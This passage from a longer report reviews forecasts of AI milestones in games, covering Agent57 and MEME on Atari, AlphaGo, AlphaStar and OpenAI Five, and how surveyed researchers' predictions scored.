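| Surround | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −9.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 2,048 | 1,747 | 2,259 | 2,624 |
| Games above human | | 51 | 52 | 51 | 54 | 57 |

Intrinsic rewards raised scores above the human tester's on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. R2D2 with a bandit, which had no intrinsic rewards, scored below the tester only on those three games.

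Skiing needed the bandit and its high discount factors. Never Give Up scored −19,818 on Skiing with separate networks but no bandit, and −4,052 with the bandit and a single network. Surround needed the separate networks, which raised Never Give Up's score from −9.3 to 9.8, while the bandit alone raised it only to −7.6.

The longer sequences helped most on Solaris, where they raised the score of one version of R2D2 from 6,566 to 52,501. But R2D2 was already at about 90% of human level on this game, and a higher discount factor was also enough to beat the human tester's score.

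Agent57's claim to have beaten the human tester on all 57 games depends on a narrow win on Skiing. It won there by 134 points, with a reported spread of 608 around its average, and its human-normalised score was 101%. Ecoffet and colleagues object that DeepMind tested it without sticky actions. The criticism is fair, but later results suggest that sticky actions would not have changed much. A successor to Agent57 by Kapturowski and colleagues beat the tester on all 57 games with sticky actions in both training and testing.

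### The cost, and how quickly it fell

Agent57 outscored the tester on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to do so on the last one, Skiing. Fan converts this to about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed, compared with 39 days for DQN.

Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, MEME, beat the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 200 times as many. On individual games, Agent57 needed on average 63 times as many frames as MEME, ranging from 9 times as many on Road Runner to 721 times as many on Skiing. With sticky actions, MEME took 505 million frames.

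MEME kept Agent57's basic design and learned more from each frame. Like DQN, Agent57 computed its targets with a target network, which slows the spread of new information. MEME computed them with the current network and skipped updates that would push an estimate too far from the target network's. When Kapturowski and colleagues went back to the slower method, performance fell more than when they removed any other change. MEME also trained all its policies on every piece of experience, whichever policy collected it, and reused experience more often.

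MEME was tuned on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Surround, so some of the reduction in the play it needed may come from knowing which games had caused trouble. After 200 million frames, the same amount of play as DQN, MEME still outscored the human tester on 54 of the 57 games, compared with 23 of 49 for DQN.

### What an observer in 2018 could have inferred

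Agent57 raised the number of games above human level only from 52 to 57, but the changes on individual games were sudden. On Pitfall!, R2D2's human-normalised score was 3% and Never Give Up's was 233%. These jumps were not visible in the median score, which barely changed, from 1,936% for R2D2 to 1,933% for Agent57.

The number of games beaten was not a much better guide. DQN beat the tester on 47% of its games in early 2015, and R2D2 on 91% in 2018. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% during 2019, within a year of the correct date. But drawing that line means assuming that the last five games were no harder than the others, so its accuracy was probably luck. The record was still R2D2's 52 games when Never Give Up appeared in early 2020, and it then rose by five at once.

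An observer at the end of 2018 could have made a better prediction by looking at why the remaining games were hard. R2D2's results showed which five games remained. RND had just beaten the human tester's score on one of them, and Go-Explore's first results suggested that Pitfall! was beatable, at least with help. Skiing's problem with the discount factor was visible from DQN's published settings. The observer could reasonably have predicted that a strong agent with a better exploration bonus and a longer horizon, which roughly describes Agent57, would beat most or all of the five.

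Measures other than score also gave some warning. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without an exploration bonus reached two rooms in 2016, one with a pseudo-count bonus reached 15, and RND often reached 22 of the first level's 24 rooms in 2018. These three figures come from different amounts of training, so they do not establish a trend. In Pitfall!, an agent can explore many rooms before it finds any treasure, so a count of rooms would have been more informative than the score, which stays at zero while exploration improves.

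The date was harder to predict. Agent57 and the later version of Go-Explore appeared within weeks of each other and used very different methods, which suggests that by 2020 the result no longer depended on one lucky idea. In 2018 there was less evidence. Each remedy was only partly developed, and Never Give Up showed that a method that beat three hard games could do badly on several easy ones. Someone still had to find a combination that worked on every game with the same settings, and no published score measured how close anyone was.

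Even the order in which agents beat the games depended on the method. Skiing was the last game that Agent57 beat, after 78 billion frames. MEME needed 721 times fewer frames to pass the human tester's score on Skiing, so it did so after about 108 million. Its last games included Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster who used Agent57's 41 years of play to measure the suite's difficulty would have been wrong by a factor of 200 within two years.

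## 2014 to 2019: forecasts about Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are contests between players, so a program's first win over a professional was a natural event for forecasters to predict. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. StarCraft II is a war game in which both sides build bases and armies at the same time and see only the areas near their own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

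### What experts said about Go

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the full-size board. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years, and Cauwet and Teytaud, in *Human vs Machine*, gave a similar figure. The predictions people made before the match varied more than that.

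The ten-year figure matches the estimate Rémi Coulom gave *Wired* in 2014. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs of the time. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, whose group had built Fuego, another leading program, noted in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that progress had slowed in recent years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually".

Others expected it sooner. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the design of the chess machine Deep Blue, predicted a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He was right about the date, but he expected the machine to win by brute-force search, whereas AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage reports two more forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted a superhuman program in four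 years. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

There were also signs in the research. In December 2014, two groups showed that neural networks trained on expert games could predict experts' moves well. American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quotes *MIT Technology Review* as saying human mastery of the game was "about to fall". The second group included David Silver and Aja Huang, who later built AlphaGo. In a paper quoted in *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, the group proposed combining such networks with search and predicted "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible".

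Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, and he said the claim that a win was far off was cherry-picked. His criticism seems fair, but his own examples have a similar weakness. He published Bowling's answer only after AlphaGo had won, and nobody knows how many pessimistic answers went unrecorded.

### The trend in playing strength

Amateur Go ranks rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets at the start. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with perhaps half the improvement coming from faster hardware.

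Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap at which a program could beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but during another period it stayed the same for three years. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* lists one program's rank on the KGS Go server as 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012. By March 2012 programs had reached 6 dan. A contributor to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) recalled that many players had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks.

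A comparison over a longer period gives a slightly slower rate. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the leading program of 1997 received 11 stones against three trainees of about amateur 6-dan strength. If that handicap was about right, programs took a little over 14 years to gain 11 stones, or about three-quarters of a stone a year.

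By mid-2014, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap. At the long-term rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in 2018. At half a stone a year, which might have seemed more realistic after the recent slowdown, they would have closed it in 2022. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, in March 2016, about two years earlier than the first forecast and six years earlier than the second.

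### How AlphaGo works

A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and games last much longer. Positions are also hard to evaluate. A chess program can start by adding up the value of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it.

From about 2005, programs avoided the second problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To evaluate a move, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If 73% of the games after move A are wins, compared with 54% after move B, A looks better. The program then simulates more games from the promising moves and looks further ahead along them.

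AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible move. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. DeepMind then improved it through self-play, in which the program plays against versions of itself and makes the winner's moves more likely. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate which side would win from a given position.

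During the search, AlphaGo explores the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is the same for every move. Take two untried moves with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01. The first starts with a bonus 40 times as large, and it takes 39 tries for its bonus to shrink to the size of the second's. The search therefore spends little time on moves an expert would ignore, unless the likelier moves turn out badly. When AlphaGo stops looking ahead along a line of play, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

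AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal ones. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won that match 4–1, and its 37th move in the second game became famous because hardly any professional would have played it.

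### Was AlphaGo a break from the trend?

Brundage argued in March 2016 that AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it looked. Earlier programs mostly came from individuals, pairs or university groups, whereas DeepMind had 15 to 20 people, including several computer Go experts, a large collection of human games and far more computing power. He thought a fair comparison should adjust for all these differences.

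DeepMind's published Elo ratings show how much the hardware mattered. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four, and DeepMind equated 230 points with roughly one amateur rank.

| Program | Processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
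| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

Assuming a trend of one rank a year, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was a little over five years ahead, well below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Assuming half a rank a year, it was between ten and eleven years ahead, just over the threshold. AI Impacts has not published a finished study of discontinuities in Go, as it has for chess, so it has not officially classified AlphaGo.

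Brundage pointed out that the one-GPU version of AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and might not have beaten the newest version of Zen, another leading program. But that comparison probably exaggerates the role of hardware. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, whereas going from 8 GPUs to 280 raised it by only 278. The one-GPU version was evidently limited by having too few GPUs, which were cheap enough that a university group could have afforded the two-GPU machine. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 also combined a neural network with tree search and had as many as 64 GPUs, yet it had reached only 5 dan. AlphaGo's training methods and value network must have made a large difference.

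Brundage also wondered how much AlphaGo depended on human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that in May had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Superhuman play therefore did not require human games, though they may have made the first success easier.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measured progress over a much longer period. Programs played better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, so crossing the human range took at least 30 years. She chose 2017 partly because the October version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him more than half the time.

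Brundage and Grace agree that AlphaGo followed a long period of progress to which faster hardware contributed a good deal. But Brundage suspected that the range of human skill was narrow, because extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the same project ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in one step. Grace's 30 years don't contradict this, because they measure how long the whole field took, not how fast one well-funded project could go. Progress also sped up during that period, since programs took about 25 years to reach 6 dan on KGS and only five more to beat the world's best player.

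Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects AI progress to be abrupt, drew a different lesson. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained little new technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". Brundage would agree that most of the ingredients were old, but the two disagree about which trend matters. Skill at Go rose suddenly, though skill for a given amount of hardware and effort may not have. The second trend is more useful for understanding why AlphaGo was so strong, but it helps predict the date only if the forecaster also knows that a large laboratory is about to try. Results from inside DeepMind could show whether its programs improved in a jump. A question raised on Issawiki is how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best was.

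Brundage also forecast the match with Lee Sedol. He extrapolated from the relationship between computing power and rating to the match's longer thinking time, and estimated a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. He wrote that AlphaGo had a "very good chance" of winning, and it did. The win doesn't confirm his extrapolation, because DeepMind had also improved the program since October. In January 2017, Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would ever win a five-game match against a very similar version on similar hardware. He marked this forecast as true a year later, after AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie 3–0, although a forecast with no end date cannot strictly be settled that early.

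### StarCraft II: a forecast that depended on a date

In the same set of forecasts, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He said he included this prediction partly because it was more interesting than some of his other forecasts. He thought a win might come from deep reinforcement learning, more hardware and researchers, and advances in hierarchical learning, in which an agent breaks a long task into subtasks. But he thought it might require longer-term breakthroughs.

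The public evidence over the next two years was discouraging. DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016, but reported in August 2017 that its first agents could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent. Brundage had also given a 60% chance that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of an annual StarCraft competition in 2017, but the best such program came fourth.

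On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. It had played Wünsch in early to mid-December 2018 and Komincz on 19 December. The event Brundage had forecast therefore happened 12 days before the deadline, although anyone who checked on New Year's Day would have concluded that it hadn't. The forecast should count as true because it was about when a program would win, not when the public would find out. At even odds, his Brier score is the same either way, but the ruling could matter a great deal for a bet, and Brundage had turned this forecast into a bet by January 2018.

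The match conditions favoured AlphaStar. All games took place on one map, and both sides had to play Protoss, one of the game's three factions, although Wünsch normally played another. DeepMind used a different agent in each game of a series, so the professionals could not learn one opponent's habits. Brundage had set no conditions that would exclude such a match.

Players also argued over whether AlphaStar's speed was fair. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about a third of a second to react. During battles, however, it could exceed 1,000 actions a minute. Professionals also reach high rates, but many of their actions are repeated clicks that change nothing, whereas AlphaStar's were precise. Because speed matters most in battles, the low average was weak evidence of fairness.

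AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a human has to move a camera. DeepMind replied that the agent shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. That version had trained for only a week, so its one loss is weak evidence of how much the wider view had helped.

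DeepMind answered most of these objections with a later test. In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public European ladder, using a camera-like view and all three factions, with a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. In October DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each faction and ranked above 99.8% of players. AlphaStar was still not clearly better than the best professionals. A forecaster who required human-like conditions would have dated the milestone nearly a year later and would not have called it a win over the world's best.

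### Dota 2: progress in public

OpenAI tested its Dota programs in public as it built them, so outsiders could see both wins and losses.

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Danil Ishutin, a professional, one against one | Won |
| August 2018 | A team of commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 |
| August 2018 | Two professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament | Lost both games |
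| April 2019 | OG, winners of the 2018 International | Won 2–0 |
| April 2019 | Public teams in an online event | Won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games |

From 2018 the program was OpenAI Five, which controlled each hero with a separate copy of one neural network. It learned by playing against itself, without using human games. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions per hero, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which early choices mattered. OpenAI addressed this partly with extra rewards for progress, such as killing enemies, and partly by raising the discount factor during training. At the start, a reward lost half its value if it was 46 seconds away, but raising the discount factor eventually extended this to five minutes.

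OpenAI's researchers wrote that they, like most of the field, had expected games this long to require new methods such as hierarchical learning. Instead, they used PPO, an existing algorithm, with a very large amount of play. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, roughly a thousand times as much play as Agent57 later needed for its last Atari game. It had used about 800 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), eight times as much as the version that lost the previous August had used.

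OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. The teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about one in five billion of the possible line-ups, and some items were banned. OpenAI Five also received the game state as data instead of reading it from the screen. It reacted in about a fifth of a second, which is fast but within human reach. In the public event, a few teams found strategies that beat it repeatedly, so it had exploitable weaknesses despite its win over the champions.

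In June 2018, OpenAI announced that it aimed to beat top professionals at The International that August. It missed that target by eight months, even though its researchers knew their own results, budget and plans better than any outside forecaster could.

### How much warning did each game give?

| | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early public sign | Neural networks predict expert moves, December 2014 | DeepMind announces its project, November 2016 | One-on-one win, August 2017 |
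| Milestone | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Grzegorz Komincz, December 2018 | OG, April 2019 |
| Time between them | 15 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| Last public result before the milestone | Win over a weaker professional | No DeepMind result near professional level | Close losses to professional teams |

StarCraft II had the longest interval but the least useful warning, because the announcement showed only that DeepMind was trying to build an agent for the game. Dota 2 had the most useful warning, because after August 2018 anyone could see that OpenAI Five was close to professional level and that OpenAI was still training it. It would have been reasonable to expect a win within a year or so, provided the restrictions stayed in place.

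A sudden rise in investment explains a different part of the surprise in each game. It probably matters most for Dota, where the system that lost in August 2018 and the one that won in April 2019 used broadly the same method. For Go, it explains why the old trend no longer predicted progress well, but darkfmcts3's results show that GPUs alone were not enough. Its role in StarCraft is harder to judge. Each agent in the December 2018 matches had trained for up to 200 years of game time, far more than hobbyists could have given their programs, but AlphaStar also started by imitating human games. In the 2019 system, an agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players.

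Extra investment doesn't appear in a trend line until its results are public. Brundage reports that at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first win became public, game AI experts generally thought a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. They were right, but to predict the date, they would have needed to know that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was already making such an effort.

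## 2016 to 2023: what surveyed AI researchers expected

The forecasts about Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 came from a handful of people, and nobody knows how many other predictions went unrecorded. A survey is less prone to this problem because its organisers choose whom to ask before they know the answers. In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team from AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, seven of which involved playing games.

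*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, of whom 352 replied. Each respondent was asked about only four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so about 38 people answered the question about Atari. The conferences cover all of machine learning, so probably few of the 38 had ever trained an agent to play a game.

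### The Atari question

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers estimated when it would be "feasible" for AI to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". "Feasible" meant that a top lab could do it within a year. A note added that this included games such as Frostbite, which had been difficult for DQN.

The team asked the question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their median answers were five, ten and 15 years. The other half estimated the chance within ten, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 50%, 60% and 92.5%. The two groups' medians matched at ten years but conflicted after that, because a 90% chance within 15 years is inconsistent with a 60% chance within 20.

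The gap was wider for the task of beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. Respondents who gave dates put the chance of success at 50% within 8.5 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at only 10% within ten years and 25% within 20.

AI Impacts found that asking for probabilities consistently led to later forecasts. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, doubts that the effect is so consistent. In Levermore's sample of ten tasks, forecasts were later for five, the same for three (including Atari) and earlier for two.

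### Three dates from one set of answers

AI Impacts' figure of ten years for Atari is the plain median of the dates that respondents gave for a 50% chance. This method is easy to understand, but it leaves out everyone who gave probabilities instead of dates.

Grace and colleagues used both groups' answers and got 8.8 years, or early 2025. They fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers. They used gamma curves, which have two parameters. The scale stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period, and the shape reflects how sure the person is of the date. Multiplying the two gives the average wait. They then averaged everyone's probability for each year and found when the average reached 50%.

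Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reanalysed the same answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and got late 2033. They drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they got early 2025 again, so the method of combining answers explains the whole difference.

An invented group of three people shows how this can happen:

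| | Shape | Scale | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who is very unsure | 1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Ben, who is confident | 10 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Cleo, who expects a long wait | 4 | 4 | 14.7 |
| Plain median | | | 5.5 |
| Averaged probabilities | | | 6.6 |
| Median shape with median scale | 4 | 4 | 14.7 |

Two of the three expect the task within six years, but the last method, which takes the middle value of each column, gives almost 15. Ann has a low shape and a high scale, and Ben has the reverse. The method therefore combines a moderate shape with a moderate scale, which gives a longer wait than either of them expects.

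Something similar probably happened with the Atari answers. About three-quarters of the people who gave dates reached even odds within 15 years of the survey, but late 2033 is more than 17 years after it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the method they chose produces more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to extreme answers. The two methods differ by less than a year for StarCraft, but for Atari, a date around 2025 or 2026 summarizes the researchers' answers much better than 2033 does.

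The choice also affects how surprising Agent57 looks. DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020. On the averaged curve, the task had slightly more than a 25% chance of being feasible by then. On Zhang and colleagues' curve, estimated from the dates they give for 25%, 50% and 75% probability, the chance was about 2%.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran a new survey in September and October 2019 and analyzed forecasts from 296 researchers. They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", because this is easier to check than whether a task is feasible. They also specified that the Atari system had to learn from scratch, without human demonstrations. Both changes made the Atari criterion harder to meet, so the forecasts should have moved later if researchers' views had stayed the same.

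The forecasts moved earlier, to even odds by 2024. The size of the shift again depends on the method, at more than nine years with Zhang and colleagues' method and a little over two years with averaged probabilities. DeepMind announced Agent57 only five to six months after the survey.

Very few respondents expected the result as soon as it came. All 21 who gave dates for Atari thought a 50% chance of success was at least two years away. Among the 15 who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within a year was 10%, although about a quarter said 60% or more.

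A researcher who had followed R2D2, RND and Go-Explore closely could reasonably have given a much higher figure than 10%. Most respondents worked on other topics and may have known little more than that no agent had yet mastered the Atari games.

Three people answered the Atari question in both surveys. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2019, which was far closer to the truth than the whole group's forecast. In 2019 they postponed that date to 2021. With only three people, the accuracy of the 2016 forecast could easily be luck.

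### Did Agent57 meet the milestone?

Grace, who helped run the 2016 survey, based her verdict of "more likely than not" partly on the near-random choice of games. She also checked who had set the human scores. A professional tester had clearly set them for 49 games, but the source was less certain for the other eight. She saw no sign that Agent57 used game-specific knowledge, but suggested waiting a few weeks in case anyone found a problem with the result. Zhang and colleagues simply counted the task as achieved.

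Levermore marked the Atari task as not achieved by February 2023, perhaps because no lab had published results for all of the several hundred Atari games. Levermore counted a task as achieved only if a lab had publicly done it, but the survey asked what a lab could do within a year, which is an easier test to pass.

If that was the reason, it seems too strict. Levermore counted the survey's poker task, playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, as achieved because a program had beaten top professionals in other matches. That verdict generalizes from games a program has played to games it hasn't, and generalizing from 57 mostly randomly chosen Atari games to the rest is at least as reasonable. Grace's verdict therefore fits the survey question better.

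The verdict makes an enormous difference to the Brier score for this question. Levermore graded the forecasts as they stood five and a half years after the survey, at the end of 2021, and rounded down to the nearest probability that researchers had given. The median forecast for Atari was 10% at five years and 50% at ten, so it counted as 10%. The table compares this with approximate readings from the two curves:

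| Way of combining the answers | Chance by the end of 2021 | Score if achieved | Score if not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median, rounded down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Averaged probabilities | about 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Median shape with median scale | about 6% | 0.88 | less than 0.01 |

Judged by the plain median, the researchers' forecasts were either almost perfect or very poor. The averaged curve is more accurate than the median if Agent57 counts, because it gives weight to the optimists, some of whom had predicted a 50% chance within only two years.

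### Forecasts for the other games

The table below shows when researchers put even odds on each of the seven game tasks, in years from mid-2016.

| Task | People who gave dates | Averaged probabilities | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 3 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 5 | 6 | No |
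| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 6.6 | No |
| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of training | 8.5 | 17.6 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | No |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after ten minutes | 10 | 12.4 | No |

Researchers who gave dates for poker in 2016 were almost exactly right. Their median date for even odds of success was mid-2019, and in July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, which beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em. Zhang and colleagues use a method that moves the 2016 forecast to mid-2021, so they describe it as about two years too late.

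It is unclear whether Pluribus could win the World Series. A reader commenting on Grace's post pointed out that poker programs don't try to exploit weak opponents, and a big tournament has many of them. Luck also plays a large part. The reader expected to win the World Series some of the time but to have almost no chance against the programs in the kind of match researchers used to test them.

In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. By most measures, researchers expected AI to master this game sooner than any other task. Only those who gave dates expected poker to come first. The researchers were too optimistic about Angry Birds. Those who gave dates put a 90% chance on AI beating the best humans within six years, but no program had done so by early 2023.

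One explanation is that no major lab tried. Zhang and colleagues note that academic groups, which usually have less computing power, won the annual Angry Birds competition in most years. The competition's organisers suspect instead that the task is hard for deep learning, since the programs have only video of the game to work with. It is difficult to tell which explanation is right without a serious attempt by a large lab.

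**StarCraft II.** The survey's task was to beat the best players at least half the time using only video of the screen. AlphaStar was not clearly better than the very best players, and it did not learn from raw video. Levermore first counted the task as achieved, then changed the verdict after a reader objected. Another reader commented on Levermore's post that the task was probably feasible, because DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed and could have trained a separate network to read the screen. The verdict doesn't affect the Brier score, because the forecast counted as even odds.

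**Learning from little play.** Researchers who gave dates expected agents to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and about five years later to beat professionals at all of the games with unlimited play. If Agent57 counts, agents reached the second milestone first. Agent57 needed 41 years of play to beat the human tester on its last game, roughly a million times as much as 20 minutes.

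The 20-minute task may have looked easy because novices, like the beginner in the 2012 study, score so badly. Still, researchers seem to have underestimated what agents could do with huge amounts of play and been too optimistic about how soon agents would learn quickly. The forecasts for Go and for a random computer game add little evidence either way, because most of the even-odds dates were still in the future in early 2023. The Go task severely limited training. AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life.

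The surveyed researchers look over-optimistic partly because a task counted as achieved only if a lab had actually done it. Levermore guessed that if top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four tasks: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, Go with limited training, and folding laundry.

### The score for all 32 tasks

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, with a plausible range of seven to 15, and estimated that researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer, so the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late.

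The researchers were less successful at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Someone who gave every task a 30% chance would also have scored about 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 30% was the right number. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

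The rounding rule probably made the researchers' forecasts look less accurate than they were. Twenty of the 32 forecasts were between 10% and 49%, and Levermore treated them all as 10%. AI achieved six of those tasks, which each added 0.81 to the total error and together account for about 70% of it.

The score is also sensitive to single verdicts. It was 0.19 when Levermore first published it, and rose to 0.21 only because Levermore changed the verdict on one task, explaining a program's moves in any computer game, to "achieved". Levermore made that change after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT and asking it to imagine Agent57 playing Montezuma's Revenge, which is weak evidence for a task covering every game. Counting Atari as achieved would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good school history essay, but left that verdict unchanged because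 the chatbot had come out too late. Counting both Atari and the essay as achieved would raise the score to 0.26, which is worse than always saying 50%.

On the seven game tasks alone, the researchers' average is 0.11 using Levermore's verdicts and 0.23 if Agent57 counts. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing text and code. The conclusion about games depends heavily on Atari and on tasks that large labs may never have tried.

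Zhang and colleagues compared the total number of tasks completed with the total expected, instead of grading each forecast. The 2016 respondents' curves implied that about four of the tracked tasks would be done by the start of 2022, and two were, Atari and poker. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The totals are close partly because Atari came much earlier than the respondents' curve implied while other tasks came later, so close totals can hide large errors on individual tasks.

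## 2013 to 2026: whether high scores meant general ability

Many researchers cared about Atari mainly because a program that could learn dozens of different games might be able to learn other things too. People disagreed from the start about how much evidence of general ability high scores would provide, partly because they meant different things by "general".

### Claims and doubts

In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues called competence across Atari games an "achievable stepping stone" towards general competence. DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN set a harder goal, saying that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations". Blüml, Tatai and colleagues quote this line in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) to dispute that agents had generalized in this way. Kumaran and Hassabis presented DQN as a general-purpose agent and a major step towards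 general AI. By 2020 Plaat more cautiously described the progress in games as a move towards "somewhat more general intelligence".

The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman raised the best-known early doubts in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They pointed out that DQN still played Frostbite badly after over 900 hours of play, compared with about two hours for the human tester. They also noted that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately switch to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over. DQN would have to train again, because its network estimates only future points. The question wording that Grace reproduces shows that the 2016 survey's note about Frostbite cited their paper.

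The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He wrote that when DQN digs a tunnel through the wall in Breakout, it has learned what to do in particular situations rather than what a wall or a tunnel is, and that small changes to the game should expose the difference.

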